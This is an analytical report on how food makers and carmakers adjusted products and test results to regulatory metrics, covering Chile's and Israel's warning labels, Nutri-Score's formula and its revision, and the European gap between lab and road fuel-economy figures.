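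If makers were trying to keep the taste the same, as managers at Chile's two largest cereal companies said they were, the total sweetness of their products should not have changed. Rebolledo, Bercholz and colleagues (2022), in *Did the sweetness of beverages change*, tested this for drinks by converting every sweetener into the amount of sugar that would taste as sweet:

total sweetness = grams of sugar + Σ (grams of each sweetener × its sweetness relative to sugar)

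One example is a 237 ml soda with 28.7 g of sugar and small amounts of two sweeteners. Acesulfame K is about 165 times as sweet as sugar, so 39.6 mg of it is as sweet as 6.5 g of sugar. Sucralose is about 600 times as sweet as sugar, so 14.5 mg is as sweet as 8.7 g. The soda is therefore as sweet as one with 43.9 g of sugar.

Researchers measured the sweetness of the drinks that 2,380 households bought in the 18 months before and after the law, using a formula in which one unit is the sweetness of one gram of sugar. Compared with a projection of the earlier trend, sweetness from sugar fell by 2.5 units per person per day, or 14.5%, and sweetness from sweeteners rose by 2.7 units, or 35.4%. Total sweetness did not change. Each person was therefore buying 2.5 g less sugar a day in drinks, or about 10 kcal.

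### Are sweeteners better than sugar?

By itself, the swap lowers sugar and calories, which is what the law was meant to do. Whether it leaves people healthier is less certain. Zancheta Ricardo and colleagues point out a lack of evidence that replacing sugar with sweeteners helps people control their weight or blood sugar, and say that the safety of consuming sweeteners for many years, especially in childhood, is not established. Some nutrition researchers worry that very sweet drinks, whatever sweetens them, teach children to prefer sweet food. If so, keeping drinks just as sweet would do harm that the octagon does not measure. Chilean preschoolers consumed 44% to 135% more of the various sweeteners after the law than before it.

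In 2023 the World Health Organization advised against using sweeteners to control weight. It made the recommendation conditional because much of the evidence of harm comes from observational studies, and people who are already overweight or at risk of diabetes may be more likely to choose sweeteners. Short trials in which researchers decide who gets sweeteners have tended to find a small weight loss when sweeteners replace sugar.

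The evidence therefore does not support treating these swaps as pure gaming, because nobody has shown that the sweeteners do as much harm as the sugar they replaced. But the fall in sugar probably overstates the gain to health. How much depends on the sweeteners' long-term effects, which researchers have not yet measured well.

### Did other nutrients get worse?

A maker could also escape a sugar warning by replacing sugar with salt or fat, as long as the food stayed below the limits for those. Barahona and colleagues found little sign of such trade-offs and concluded that products that improved on one nutrient usually improved on others too. Solid foods that dropped below the calorie limit, for example, also lost an average of 3.5 g of saturated fat and 292 mg of sodium per 100 g. Liquids that dropped below the sugar limit also lost sodium, and their fat content hardly changed.

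In Barahona and colleagues' data, solid foods that dropped below the sugar limit lost 11.7 g of sugar per 100 g but gained an average of 206 mg of sodium, half the final sodium limit. They do not treat this as a trade-off. The foods they studied include soups and condiments, so a few very salty products could account for much of the average. But Rebolledo and colleagues, who surveyed best-selling foods, also found that median sodium in breakfast cereals rose from 183 mg to 275 mg as sugar fell. They suggest that makers used salt to keep the flavour strong.

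Most cereals stayed under the 400 mg limit, so the extra salt added no warnings. A shopper who compared only octagons would see the cereal improve, although part of the gain came with more salt. Saturated fat also rose in some foods. The share of ready meals over the limit rose from 15% to 30%, even though the law gave makers a reason to cut saturated fat. These cases are a minority, and sodium fell in most savoury foods. Whether makers replaced that sodium with other salts or flavour enhancers is unknown.

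### Local and foreign producers in Israel

Chile's nationwide law left no unaffected products for comparison, but a similar law in Israel partly avoids this problem. In December 2017, Israel approved red warning labels for foods high in sugar, sodium or saturated fat. The labels took effect in January 2020, and the limits became stricter a year later. *Strategic Adaptation to Future Demand Shifts* (Avishay-Rizi and Reshef, 2025) compares Israeli producers, who sell mainly at home, with international ones, for whom Israel is a tiny market. It uses data on the contents of nearly 4,000 products, which research assistants recorded between 2017 and 2021.

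Osem, a large Israeli company, makes 85% of its ketchup sales in Israel, while Heinz makes less than 0.5% of its ketchup sales there. Osem introduced a low-sodium ketchup before the labels took effect, and Heinz said it would keep its international recipe.

The same pattern held across the market. By 2020, Israeli makers had brought 137 of their 1,007 products due to carry a warning (14%) below a limit. International makers did this for 7 of 554 (1%). When Avishay-Rizi and Reshef included products never near a limit, the share of Israeli products below the sugar limit rose 2 percentage points more than the international share, and the share below the sodium limit rose 5.5 points more. The effect on saturated fat was weaker, at 1.5 points. Israeli nutrition designers told them that saturated fat is harder to adjust because it arises during manufacturing, whereas makers usually add sugar and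 sodium.

Any existing shift among Israeli shoppers toward healthier food would affect local firms more than foreign ones, but it is unlikely to explain the result. A general taste for healthier food would have produced changes of every size. Instead, almost all the products that changed had started just above a limit and ended just below it, while products far above it hardly changed. Israeli makers were also no more likely than international ones to make changes that left a product above the limit.

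Firms also anticipated where shoppers would care about the labels. Israeli products were about 5 percentage points more likely to escape the sugar label in categories where shoppers later avoided labelled products than in categories where they did not. Larger firms predicted shoppers' reactions better than small ones. New products were also less likely to exceed the limits.

Avishay-Rizi and Reshef's study of Israel's warning labels is the strongest evidence that the labels themselves cause reformulation, especially since Israel's rule, unlike Chile's, does not limit advertising. It is much weaker evidence about health. The study tracked the regulated nutrients but not the ingredients that replaced them, and a product that moves from just above a limit to just below it may differ little for the person eating it.

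### Earlier labels in the United States

The same question had come up earlier with American food labels. Since 2006, the US Food and Drug Administration has required food makers to list trans fat on labels, which raises the risk of heart disease and came mainly from partially hydrogenated oils. *Getting rid of trans fats in the US diet* (Unnevehr and Jagmanaite, 2008) documented how makers changed their products.

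The labelling rule lets a maker declare 0 g of trans fat if a serving contains less than 0.5 g. A maker of crackers with 0.6 g per serving can declare 0 g by removing 0.2 g, and then has no reason to remove the other 0.4 g. Someone who eats five servings in a day takes in 2 g of trans fat from a food labelled as having none. That is close to the World Health Organization's recommended maximum of about 2.2 g a day for a person who eats 2,000 kcal.

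Products that fell from several grams of trans fat to 0.4 g were still much better than before, although the rounding rule hid the remaining harm. In 2015 the Food and Drug Administration decided that partially hydrogenated oils were no longer generally recognised as safe, which in effect removed them from the food supply. That decision applied to the ingredient itself, so firms could not comply by reducing trans fat to an amount that rounds to zero.

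The older and broader US nutrition panel, a standard table of nutrients that the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990 required on most packaged food, had a less encouraging result. *Unintended Nutrition Consequences* (Moorman, Ferraro and Huber, 2012) compared brands covered by the law with products that were not. The nutritional quality of the covered brands fell relative to the others, and their taste improved.

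This is the opposite of what economists would expect if firms put their effort into whatever they must report, since the law required them to report nutrition but not taste. Moorman and co-authors suggest that makers feared shoppers would take better nutrition as a sign of worse taste, and so competed on taste. The same issue of the journal included responses to the study, *Commentaries and Reply to "Unintended Nutrition Consequences"* (2012).

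Label design may partly explain the difference from Chile. The US panel is a table of numbers, usually on the back or side of the package, and a small increase in fat or sugar changes one number slightly. A Chilean manufacturer whose product goes a gram over the limit has to print a black octagon on the front.

### Mexico's notice for sweeteners

When Mexico adopted warning octagons in October 2020, it tried to close the gap that food makers had used in Chile. The octagons cover calories, added sugars, saturated fat, trans fat and sodium. Products with sweeteners must also carry a notice that sweeteners are not recommended for children, as *Influence of the cautionary legend on non-nutritive sweetener (NNS) on preference* describes. Products with caffeine carry a similar notice.

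A Mexican drink maker that replaces sugar with sucralose swaps an octagonal warning label for a sweetener notice, so its package can no longer be free of warnings. Salgado, Pedraza and colleagues (2025), in *Product reformulation in non-alcoholic beverages and foods*, explain that a maker can avoid the octagons by cutting the regulated nutrients but can avoid the sweetener notice only by removing the sweeteners. Because using less sweetener does not remove the notice, there is no sweetener limit for products to cluster under.

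The notice has drawbacks. It warns parents about ingredients whose long-term effects are uncertain, and it could persuade some makers to keep sugar just under the limit when a sweetener would have let them remove more. It also covers only a substitution regulators already knew about, so it would not reveal a cereal maker adding salt up to the sodium limit. Even so, other countries may copy it. According to *The "pro-inflammatory imprint" of ultra-processed food exposure*, experts in Brazil and elsewhere have called for separate warnings on sweeteners, partly because makers also use them to avoid sugar taxes.

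## Does a graded score that firms may leave off work differently?

Chile's octagonal label warns about one nutrient at a time, and the law requires firms to print it. Nutri-Score, which France introduced in October 2017, is voluntary and combines seven features of a food into a single grade, from a dark green A to a dark orange E. Belgium, Germany, Spain and several other countries have since adopted it, also as a voluntary label. The scale gives firms four thresholds to aim for instead of one, but a firm that dislikes its grade can leave it off the package.

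### How the grade works

*Nutri-Score Frequently Asked Questions* (2022), a guide from the French public health agency, sets out the original formula. Per 100 g, a food gets 0 to 10 points for each of four things that people should limit, and loses 0 to 5 points for each of three things that they should eat more of:

score = (energy + sugar + saturated fat + sodium) − (fibre + protein + fruit and vegetables)

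A lower score is healthier. For solid foods, a score of −1 or less earns an A, 0 to 2 a B, 3 to 10 a C, 11 to 18 a D, and 19 or more an E. If a food has 11 or more points for things to limit, its protein doesn't count unless the food also earns the full 5 points for fruit and vegetables. This stops most very sugary or salty foods from getting a good grade just for containing protein.

A typical children's cereal shows how much can depend on a single point. Gréa, Dittmann and colleagues (2025), in *Using the Nutri-Score to visualise food reformulation in Germany*, give the average contents of children's cereals on sale in Germany in 2019. The original formula turns them into these points:

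| Per 100 g | Content | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 390 kcal (1,633 kJ) | 4 |
| Sugar | 22.9 g | 5 |
| Saturated fat | 1.6 g | 1 |
| Sodium | 172 mg | 1 |
| **To limit** | | **11** |
| Fibre | 6.1 g | 5 |
| Protein | 8.4 g | 5, not counted |
| Fruit and vegetables | under 40% | 0 |

The score is 11 − 5 = 6, a C. The fifth sugar point starts above 22.5 g, so a maker who removes half a gram of sugar, leaving 22.4 g, brings the total from 11 to 10. Protein then counts, and the score improves by six points to 10 − 5 − 5 = 0, a B. If the maker also cuts saturated fat from 1.6 g to 0.9 g, the score falls to −1 and the cereal gets an A, although more than a fifth of it is still sugar.

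A combined score lets a firm offset one ingredient with another, such as sugar with fibre. In Chile, by contrast, a cereal with too much sugar carries a warning no matter how much fibre it has. Combining ingredients in one score gives firms more ways to improve a food, but also more ways to improve its grade cheaply.

Firms that join must normally put the grade on all their products within two years, so they cannot label only those that score best. By early 2022 more than 500 firms had joined, accounting for about half of the food products in France. Christoph Bauner, a UMass Amherst economist who has studied the scheme, told the university that firms selling mostly unhealthy food are more likely to stay out.

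### How much shoppers responded

Many studies of front-of-package labels are experiments in which people judge or choose products, and these often find clear effects. Fewer studies examine real purchases, and their results are less encouraging. One study of British supermarket sales found no significant effect from traffic-light labels, and a meta-analysis by Ikonen and co-authors found that labels help people identify healthier food but only weakly affect what they buy.

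The best evidence on Nutri-Score is a randomised trial in 60 French supermarkets. Dubois and co-authors (2021), in *Effects of front-of-pack labels on the nutritional quality of supermarket food purchases*, put labels on 1,266 products in four food categories and analysed about 1.7 million purchases. Of the four label designs they tested, Nutri-Score worked best. It raised purchases of the healthiest third of products in each category by 14% but did not change purchases of the other products. The nutritional score of the labelled food people bought improved by 0.142 points, or 2.5%. Grade C alone spans eight points.

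Across the four labels, the effects were on average 17 times smaller than in comparable laboratory studies. Laboratory participants have few distractions and may guess that the researchers care about health, while supermarket shoppers often buy what they bought last time. A regulator relying on laboratory results would therefore expect far more consumer switching than a label is likely to produce. The trial measured only switching, because the researchers labelled existing products whose recipes stayed the same.

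### New products in France

To find out how firms responded, Bauner and Rahman (2023), in *The Effect of Front-Of-Package Nutrition Labelling on Product Composition*, studied cereals, popcorn and potato snacks that firms launched or altered between 2014 and 2021. They calculated a score for every product, whether or not its package displayed one, so their results do not depend on which firms chose to use the label. They reached the same conclusions in the journal version (2024).

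They compared France with Italy and the United Kingdom, which had not adopted Nutri-Score:

effect = (change in French scores) − (change in Italian and British scores)

They also tested for bunching by counting products with the highest score allowed for a grade, such as 2 for a B or 10 for a C.

| | Products | Effect on score | Effect on share of products just inside a grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakfast cereals | 3,113 | −1.0 | +3.1 percentage points |
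| Popcorn | 602 | −3.2 | +7.4 percentage points |
| Potato snacks | 2,120 | −0.4 | −2.4 percentage points (not significant) |

New products became healthier in all three categories, although the evidence for potato snacks is weak. The popcorn improvement is large, since four points separate the best C from an A. New cereals had less sugar and sodium and more fibre and protein. Potato snacks mainly gained fibre, and some also gained saturated fat.

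A general improvement in scores could push products just past a threshold even if no maker was aiming for it. Bauner and Rahman checked this by repeating the bunching test 1,000 times with thresholds chosen at random. The real thresholds produced a larger effect than 95% of the random ones for popcorn and 84% for cereals. The evidence that makers aimed for a grade is therefore fairly good for popcorn and only suggestive for cereals.

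The comparison covers three countries, and only France adopted the label. Anything else that changed French food after 2017 but did not affect Italy or the UK would look like an effect of Nutri-Score. The French food industry's voluntary agreements with the government are one possibility.

The small number of countries also makes the reported precision misleading. Bauner and Rahman report a standard error of about 0.1 points for popcorn, but they had only 152 French popcorn products, whose scores had a standard deviation of about 8. A simple comparison of French popcorn before and after 2017 would have a standard error of at least 1.3 points. The cereal result is smaller but more believable, because it comes from many more products and because scores in the three countries had moved in parallel before the label. Even for cereal, the study covers what firms launched, not what people ate.

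### Children's cereals in Germany

Germany adopted Nutri-Score in 2020. Gréa and colleagues compared 888 cereals on sale in 2019 with 1,473 in 2022. The average children's cereal lost 5.8 g of sugar per 100 g (25.5%) and almost half its salt, but gained 1.8 g of fat (32%). Its calories did not change. A gram of fat has more than twice the calories of a gram of sugar, so the extra fat replaced about 16 of the 23 kcal that the lost sugar had supplied, and extra protein and fibre replaced most of the rest.

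Most of this came from new products. Only 424 of the 888 cereals were still on sale in 2022, and 44 of those had moved to a better grade and 16 to a worse one. Of the 60 children's cereals among the 424, eight had moved to a better grade and six to a worse one. Mueslis and porridges, which usually contain less sugar and more fat, came to make up a larger share of children's cereals, so the rise in fat mostly reflects a change in the kinds of cereal on sale. In existing recipes, a cut of 8 g of sugar might come with only 0.5 g more fat.

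Some of the largest improvements in individual products came from replacing palm oil with sunflower oil. The formula adds one penalty point for every gram of saturated fat but only one for every 3 or 4 g of sugar, so changing the oil can be an easy way to get a better grade.

Nutri-Score may have had little to do with these changes. The German food industry had separately pledged to cut the sugar in children's cereals by at least 20% by the end of 2025. The grade appeared on fewer than 10% of cereals soon after its introduction and on 28% about a year later. Gréa and colleagues had no sales data, so they could not tell whether children ate less sugar.

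They also found that reformulated products often barely reached the next grade, but this is weak evidence of gaming. They used the formula that scientists revised in 2023 to score products that makers had designed under the old one. Many cereals were only a point or two from a better grade under the new formula, so a small, unplanned improvement would have been enough to reach it.

### Rival products in the United States

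A voluntary label can also affect firms that do not use it. In the United States, two food industry groups launched Facts Up Front, a front-of-package label that repeats a product's calories, saturated fat, sodium and sugar. It shows numbers without a grade, so firms have no threshold to aim for.

Lim, Rishika and colleagues (2020), in *Competitive Effects of Front-of-Package Nutrition Labeling Adoption on Nutritional Quality*, followed 21,096 products in 44 categories over 16 years. They compared categories where some firms began using front-of-package nutrition labels with categories where none had. After the labels appeared in a category, its other products became healthier too. Makers cut calories, sugar, sodium and saturated fat, the items the label displays. The effect was stronger for expensive brands, for brands with few products, and in unhealthy or highly competitive categories.

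Lim and colleagues argue that the label makes nutrition easier to compare, so firms start competing on it, much as price comparison websites make firms compete on price. If that is right, comparing labelled products with their unlabelled rivals underestimates the effect of a voluntary label, because the rivals improve as well. The main doubt is that firms chose when to adopt the label, and may have done so in categories where shoppers already wanted healthier food. Lim and colleagues checked for this in several ways, but they could not assign labels at random, which the French supermarket trial did.

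The compulsory US nutrition panel had the opposite result, perhaps because shoppers can more easily miss a table on the back of a package than a few figures on the front.

### How scientists repaired the formula

Experience with the original formula showed several weaknesses. Scientists from the participating countries revised it, and France made the new version official in the health ministry's *Arrêté du 14 mars 2025*. A food can now get up to 15 points for sugar and 20 for salt, instead of 10 each, and needs more fibre and protein to earn the same number of points. The threshold between A and B also moved slightly, from −1 to 0. The German children's cereal shows the effect, assuming that everything except the sugar stays the same:

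| Sugar per 100 g | Original formula | Revised formula |
|---|---|---|
| 22.9 g | 6 (C) | 10 (C) |
| 22.4 g | 0 (B) | 10 (C) |
| 18 g | −1 (A) | 9 (C) |
| 14 g | −1 (A) | 4 (C) |
| 6.8 g | −3 (A) | 2 (B) |

Under the revised formula, cutting half a gram of sugar no longer changes the grade. The maker would have to remove about 16 g to reach a B through sugar alone. The new formula describes the cereal much more accurately, but it may also weaken the incentive to make a modest improvement. A maker who cuts the sugar from 22.9 g to 14 g lowers the score by six points, but the package still shows a C.

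The revision also moved drinkable yogurt and drinks with more than 80% milk from the solid-food formula to the drinks formula, which is much stricter about sugar and energy. The old rules had counted them as solid food because officials wanted to give them credit for protein and calcium. For example, a sweetened drinkable yogurt might have 300 kJ, 10 g of sugar, 1 g of saturated fat, 0.1 g of salt and 2.9 g of protein per 100 ml. As a solid food it gets two points for sugar and loses one for protein, for a score of 1 and a B. Under the new drinks formula it gets eight points for sugar and six for energy and loses six for protein, for a score of 8 and a D.

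Plain milk now also counts as a drink, and water is the only drink that can get an A. BakeryandSnacks' *Nutri-Score in the dock* (2026) reports that semi-skimmed milk fell from A to B and whole milk from B to C.

Drinks with sweeteners now get four extra points. A zero-sugar soda used to score 0 or 1, which earned a B, and now scores 4, which is a C. An ordinary soda with 10 g of sugar per 100 ml gets an E under both formulas, so its maker now gains two grades instead of three by replacing all the sugar with sweetener.

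Replacing only some of the sugar with sweetener can now lower a drink's grade. A soda with 4.8 g of sugar gets a C without sweetener and a D with it, whereas in Chile neither version would carry a sugar warning. Mexico's separate notice also discourages sweeteners, but a combined score requires a decision about how bad they are relative to sugar. The four points added for sweetener reflect a judgment about a health effect that researchers have not settled.

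### Leaving the scheme

In Chile, a firm whose product failed a stricter limit had to print the warning or change the recipe. In France, a firm facing a lower grade could instead remove the Nutri-Score logo. Danone began removing it from Actimel, a drinkable yogurt, in September 2024. According to Le Courrier de France's *Nutri-Score* (2026), Danone did so because the grade would have fallen from an A or a B to a D, and it left the product unchanged.

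BakeryandSnacks reports that Danone, one of the first companies to adopt Nutri-Score, left because it disagreed with the new formula, and that the industry's interest in the label has declined more generally. Danone reasonably argues that yogurt differs from soft drinks because it supplies protein and calcium. But the old rules had put a sugary drink in the same grade as far less sugary foods, so the previous grade was hardly a neutral starting point.

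Withdrawals like this make the remaining labels look better than the market as a whole. If every drinkable yogurt with a D left the scheme, the average displayed grade would improve even though nobody was eating better. Danone's customers could suspect a bad grade only if they noticed the logo was gone.

Withdrawal also makes it harder for officials to correct a metric. Firms are happy to display a score based on a lenient formula, but if officials adopt a stricter one, firms will take the score off some of the products that it would have exposed. France notified the European Commission of its new rules in October 2023 but did not publish them until March 2025. A deputy in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, suggested in a question to the government that pressure from food companies had caused the delay.

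### Parliament and the courts

Supporters of Nutri-Score responded by trying to make it compulsory. In December 2025 the Assemblée nationale rejected a compulsory label by 120 votes to 117. After a public petition, deputies tried again through the social security budget, and on 22 October 2026 they lost by 63 votes to 62. *Ont-ils voté ce qu'ils ont dit ?*, an analysis by ExpectPatient, a group that supports the label, found that only 28 of the 148 deputies who had signed the amendments took part in that vote. Some earlier versions had exempted traditional products with a protected origin, but most of the conservative deputies who had asked for the exemption still voted against those versions.

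The October vote left the label voluntary. Gréa and colleagues note that current EU rules only allow voluntary use, so a French requirement might not have survived a legal challenge anyway. France has pushed the European Commission to make the label compulsory throughout the EU, according to Just Drinks' *Lactalis challenge to Nutri-Score to go before top EU court*.

Lactalis, another French dairy company, wants the courts to annul the order that adopted the revised formula. It brought the case to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. On 16 June 2026, as Conventus Law explains, the judges dismissed several of the company's arguments but sent two questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union:

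- May a country recommend a label that does not show energy and each nutrient separately? If not, the single letter itself has no legal basis in France.
- If it may, can the label count things outside the standard nutrition table, such as fruit and vegetables or sweeteners? If not, officials would have to remove them from the formula.

A ruling against counting sweeteners would undo part of the fix, because without the four extra points a zero-sugar soda would score 0 and get its B back. Neither question is about classifying drinkable yogurt as a drink, which angered the dairy companies. The French case is on hold until the EU court answers, probably between late 2027 and mid-2028, since such rulings usually take 18 months to two years.

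## Did ratings on cars change the cars or the test results?

Both changed, but in Europe the test results improved much more than the cars did. A laboratory can measure how much sugar a cereal contains, but a car's fuel use depends on the driver, the weather and the traffic, so regulators can compare cars only by putting them all through the same test. A carmaker can get a better figure by building a more efficient car, or by finding ways to use less fuel in the test that don't save as much on the road.

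### How a fuel economy figure is produced

The US Environmental Protection Agency repeats some of the carmakers' own tests in its laboratory. A trained driver takes the car through a fixed schedule of speeds and stops while its wheels turn on rollers, and the laboratory calculates how much fuel it burned from the carbon in the exhaust. One schedule imitates city driving and another highway driving.

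The rollers have to resist the wheels as much as the air and road would. To set them, the maker lets the car coast to a stop on a track and measures how quickly it slows down. An error in this coast-down test affects the laboratory results, because a car that seems to roll too easily will meet too little resistance on the rollers.

Cars burn more fuel in traffic than in laboratory tests, so the agency lowers the results before they go on the label. For many years before the 2008 models, it took 10% off the city result and 22% off the highway result, then rounded each to a whole number. A car that scored 32.7 miles per gallon in the city test came out at 29.4 and got a 29. A car that scored 32.8 came out at 29.5 and got a 30, as did any car that scored up to 33.8. Since 2008 the adjustment has also used tests with faster driving, air conditioning and cold weather.

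Governments use the same test for more than the label, and each use gives makers a different reason to want a better figure.

| Use | Version of the figure | What the maker gains from a better one |
|---|---|---|
| US label | Adjusted, in whole numbers | Sales or a higher price, if buyers care |
| US Gas Guzzler Tax, on cars but not SUVs or pickups | Unadjusted, with cutoffs such as 22.5 miles per gallon | A tax cut on that model |
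| US fleet standards | Unadjusted, averaged over the cars a maker sells | Smaller fines, until Congress set them to zero in 2025 |
| EU label and advertising | The test result | Sales or a higher price, if buyers care |
| EU fleet standard | The test result as carbon dioxide, averaged over the cars a maker sells | Smaller fines |
| Car taxes in many European countries | The test result as carbon dioxide | A tax cut on that model |

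### Clusters at the American cutoffs

The Gas Guzzler Tax and the US label use different versions of the fuel economy figure, so their cutoffs fall in different places. This helps separate the two incentives behind the clusters that Sallee and Slemrod found. A cluster just above a tax cutoff shows that carmakers were responding to the tax, and one just above a rounding point on the label shows that they cared what buyers would see.

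The tax starts at $1,000 for a car just below 22.5 miles per gallon and rises in steps to $7,700 as mileage falls. Improving a car from 22.4 to 22.5 saves about 30 gallons of fuel over 150,000 miles and $1,000 in tax.

Carmakers can gain a tenth of a mile per gallon in many ways, such as fitting tyres that roll more easily, using thinner oil or changing a gear ratio. Chevrolet fitted manual Corvettes with a device that blocks second and third gear when the driver accelerates gently, so the driver has to shift from first to fourth. This saves fuel in the test, where acceleration is gentle, and it helped the car avoid the tax. Owners who dislike the device can buy a cheap plug that disables it.

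Most changes of this kind also save a little fuel on the road, just as removing half a gram of sugar to avoid a warning makes a cereal slightly less sugary, so the ratings may still be accurate. Clustering at the cutoffs shows that makers aimed for them, but checking whether the ratings were accurate requires a second measure of fuel use.

### The gap between laboratory and road in Europe

The EU fleet standard applies to the average of all the cars a maker sells. Lowering any model's official figure helps the maker comply, so there is no cutoff for individual models to cluster at. Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, instead compared official figures with the fuel drivers bought.

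Their data came from Travelcard, a Dutch company whose cards pay for fuel, mostly for people with company cars. At each fill-up the pump recorded the litres and the driver typed in the car's mileage. After discarding unreliable entries, Reynaert and Sallee had 24 million fill-ups by about 266,000 drivers between 2004 and 2015. For each one they calculated

gap = (fuel use on the road − official fuel use) ÷ official fuel use

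so a car with a rating of 5 litres per 100 km that really uses 6 has a gap of 20%.

On-road fuel use exceeded the official figure by about 12% for cars released in the late 1990s and by almost 55% for those released in 2014. Official fuel use fell from 6.2 litres per 100 km for 2006 models to less than 4 for 2014 models, while on-road fuel use fell only from 6.5 litres for 2008 models to 5.9 for 2014 models. Reynaert and Sallee estimate that around 65% of the official improvement since the new policies began was false.

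European cars had carried labels based on this test for roughly a decade before the gap widened, so the labels alone are unlikely to explain it. Taxes and fines fit the timing much better. The EU announced its fleet standard in 2007, passed it into law in 2009 and phased it in from 2012 to 2015. France, Spain, Germany and the Netherlands all linked car taxes to official carbon emissions between 2008 and 2010. No maker met the EU standard when it was announced, and makers that left their cars unchanged would have faced an average fine of €1,250 per car.

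Timing is also the main weakness of this evidence. The policies came in gradually and affected every maker, so there is no untouched group for comparison, and nobody can separate the effect of the EU standard from that of the national taxes. Reynaert and Sallee did rule out several other explanations, such as drivers taking less care to save fuel in more efficient cars. Diesels are about 30% more efficient than petrol cars, but their gap was no larger and grew no faster. After various controls for the model, the distance driven and the date or age of the car, the gap for 2014 cars was still 34 to 46 percentage points wider than for the oldest ones.

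The gap also widened for each of the ten brands with the most data, while the spread between individual cars hardly changed. An incentive based on a fleet average should produce this pattern, because a maker gains as much from a flattering figure on a small car as on a large one.

### How makers got better results

Independent laboratories ran Europe's old test, the New European Driving Cycle, but carmakers paid them. The rules were loose and did not expressly forbid carmakers to submit modified cars. Drawing on media and industry accounts, Reynaert and Sallee describe carmakers removing optional equipment to save weight, taking off side mirrors and roof racks, taping over seams in the bodywork and over-inflating the tyres. American rules were much more explicit about the test car and the procedure.

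Transport & Environment (2018), which campaigns for cleaner transport, cites an analysis for Britain's Climate Change Committee in which loose test rules were by far the largest cause of the growing gap. The group has an interest in making carmakers look bad, but the practices it describes match the other accounts.

Some makers also fitted technology that works better in the test than on the road, such as start-stop systems, which switch off the engine when the car is standing still. The old test cycle kept the car stationary for almost a quarter of the time. Start-stop has some benefit in town but saves nothing on a motorway. Makers could also tune an engine for the exact speeds and accelerations in the cycle.

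### Who gains from a flattering figure?

A buyer who believes a false rating may choose a car that costs more to run than expected. In a market without fines or taxes, the maker can also charge the buyer extra for fuel savings that do not exist.

Reynaert and Sallee argue that a fleet standard reverses the effect on prices. To comply honestly, a maker has to shift its sales from inefficient cars to efficient ones, which it can do by charging more for the first and less for the second. Many buyers end up paying more or driving a car they like less. Gaming lets the maker avoid this, and buyers get some of the saving. In simulations of the European market, the effect on prices was about ten times as large as the loss from mistaken choices under many of the assumptions they tried, so buyers as a group came out ahead even when they believed inaccurate ratings.

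This counts only buyers' private gains and losses and leaves out the damage from the extra carbon. Gaming a well-designed standard still makes society worse off. Reynaert and Sallee value the emission cuts that existed only on paper at $1.2 billion a year across Europe from 2010 to 2014, using a cost of $40 per ton of carbon.

The result also depends on how makers would have complied without gaming. The simulations assume they would have changed which cars they sell. But in a separate study of the EU standard, Reynaert found that makers cut their official emissions by 14% through better technology and gaming, not by changing the mix of cars they sold. More efficient engines would also have saved buyers fuel, so honest compliance may have hurt buyers less than the simulations suggest, and the gain from gaming may have been smaller.

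A fleet standard also makes gaming more tempting. In the simulations, it roughly tripled a maker's gain from gaming when all its rivals stayed honest.

### A new test and meters in the cars

The EU began replacing the old test in 2017 with the Worldwide harmonised Light vehicles Test Procedure, which better reflects real driving. As the European Commission explains, national authorities must now also check official values by testing cars already in use. Since 2021, new cars with combustion engines must carry a meter that records fuel use and distance travelled.

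In *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?*, a report for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026) compared meter readings from about 8 million cars with their official values. They also used Spritmonitor, a German website where drivers log their own fuel use.

| Source of road figures | Test | Cars registered or released in | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
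| Dutch fuel cards (Reynaert and Sallee) | Old | 1998 or before | about 12% |
| Dutch fuel cards | Old | 2014 | almost 55% |
| German drivers' logs (Díaz and colleagues) | Old | 2001 | 4% |
| German drivers' logs | Old | 2016 | 37% |
| German drivers' logs | New | 2021 to 2023 | 11% to 12% |
| On-board meters | New | 2021 | 18% |
| On-board meters | New | 2023 | 19% |
| On-board meters, plug-in hybrids | New | 2021 | 265% |
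| On-board meters, plug-in hybrids | New | 2023 | 401% |

All rows except the last two exclude plug-in hybrids, though the Dutch data may include some. The Dutch gaps are larger than the German ones, perhaps because employers paid for the Dutch drivers' fuel, while the German drivers, who logged every fill-up, probably cared about saving it. These habits affect the size of the gap more than its trend. TNO (2025), a Dutch research institute, reports that the fuel-card data can be verified with the meters and represent the Dutch fleet well.

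Owners have to consent before a garage passes on the meter readings, and the data covered only 13% of the combustion cars registered in 2023. Agence Europe's *CO2 emissions from cars around 20% higher in real-life conditions* reports that the European Commission's first analysis put the gap between real-world and official CO2 emissions at 23.7% for 2021 petrol cars and 18.1% for 2021 diesel cars.

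The new test considerably narrowed the gap between official and road emissions for ordinary cars, although changing the test does not make a car use less fuel. An earlier report (ICCT 2024) converted the new results to the old scale to track combustion and hybrid cars over a longer period. Between 2009 and 2022, their official emissions fell by 19.5%, but their road emissions fell by only 5.8%.

Progress since then has come mainly from electric cars. Díaz and colleagues found that official emissions for all new cars fell by 28% between 2018 and 2023 and estimated that road emissions fell by 15%. Excluding zero-emission cars, official emissions fell by 16% and estimated road emissions by 1%.

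The change of test also gave carmakers an incentive to score badly. The EU planned to set later targets as percentage cuts from each maker's results on the new test, so a worse starting result would mean an easier target. Transport & Environment calculated in *Ending the cheating and collusion* that adding 10 g/km to the new results would wipe out more than half of the fuel savings expected from the rules up to 2025.

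### Why plug-in hybrids are so far off

A plug-in hybrid has a battery that the owner can charge and an engine that takes over when the battery runs down. Its official figure depends on an assumption about how often people drive on electricity:

official emissions = (1 − assumed electric share) × emissions when the engine does the driving

Official tests of plug-in hybrids assumed that 84% of driving was electric, but the share on the road was 27%, according to the Irish Examiner's *Plug-in hybrids pollute almost as much as petrol cars, report finds*. If a car emits 150 g/km when running on its engine, its official figure would be 24 g/km at the assumed share, but it would emit about 110 g/km at the actual share.

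The newest official data, which the European Environment Agency (2026) published on 3 September, are worse. They cover 9.9 million cars and vans registered from 2021 to 2024. Transport & Environment's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim* calculates from them that plug-in hybrids registered in 2024 averaged 24 g/km in the test and 145 g/km on the road. The road figure was only 14% below the 169 g/km that combustion cars averaged. Compared with plug-in hybrids registered in 2023, the test average was 15% lower and the road average was 5% higher.

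Regulators chose the assumption, so this gap is partly a fault in the metric rather than the result of makers manipulating the test. But makers have a reason to exploit that fault, because a plug-in hybrid lowers their official average whether or not anyone charges the car.

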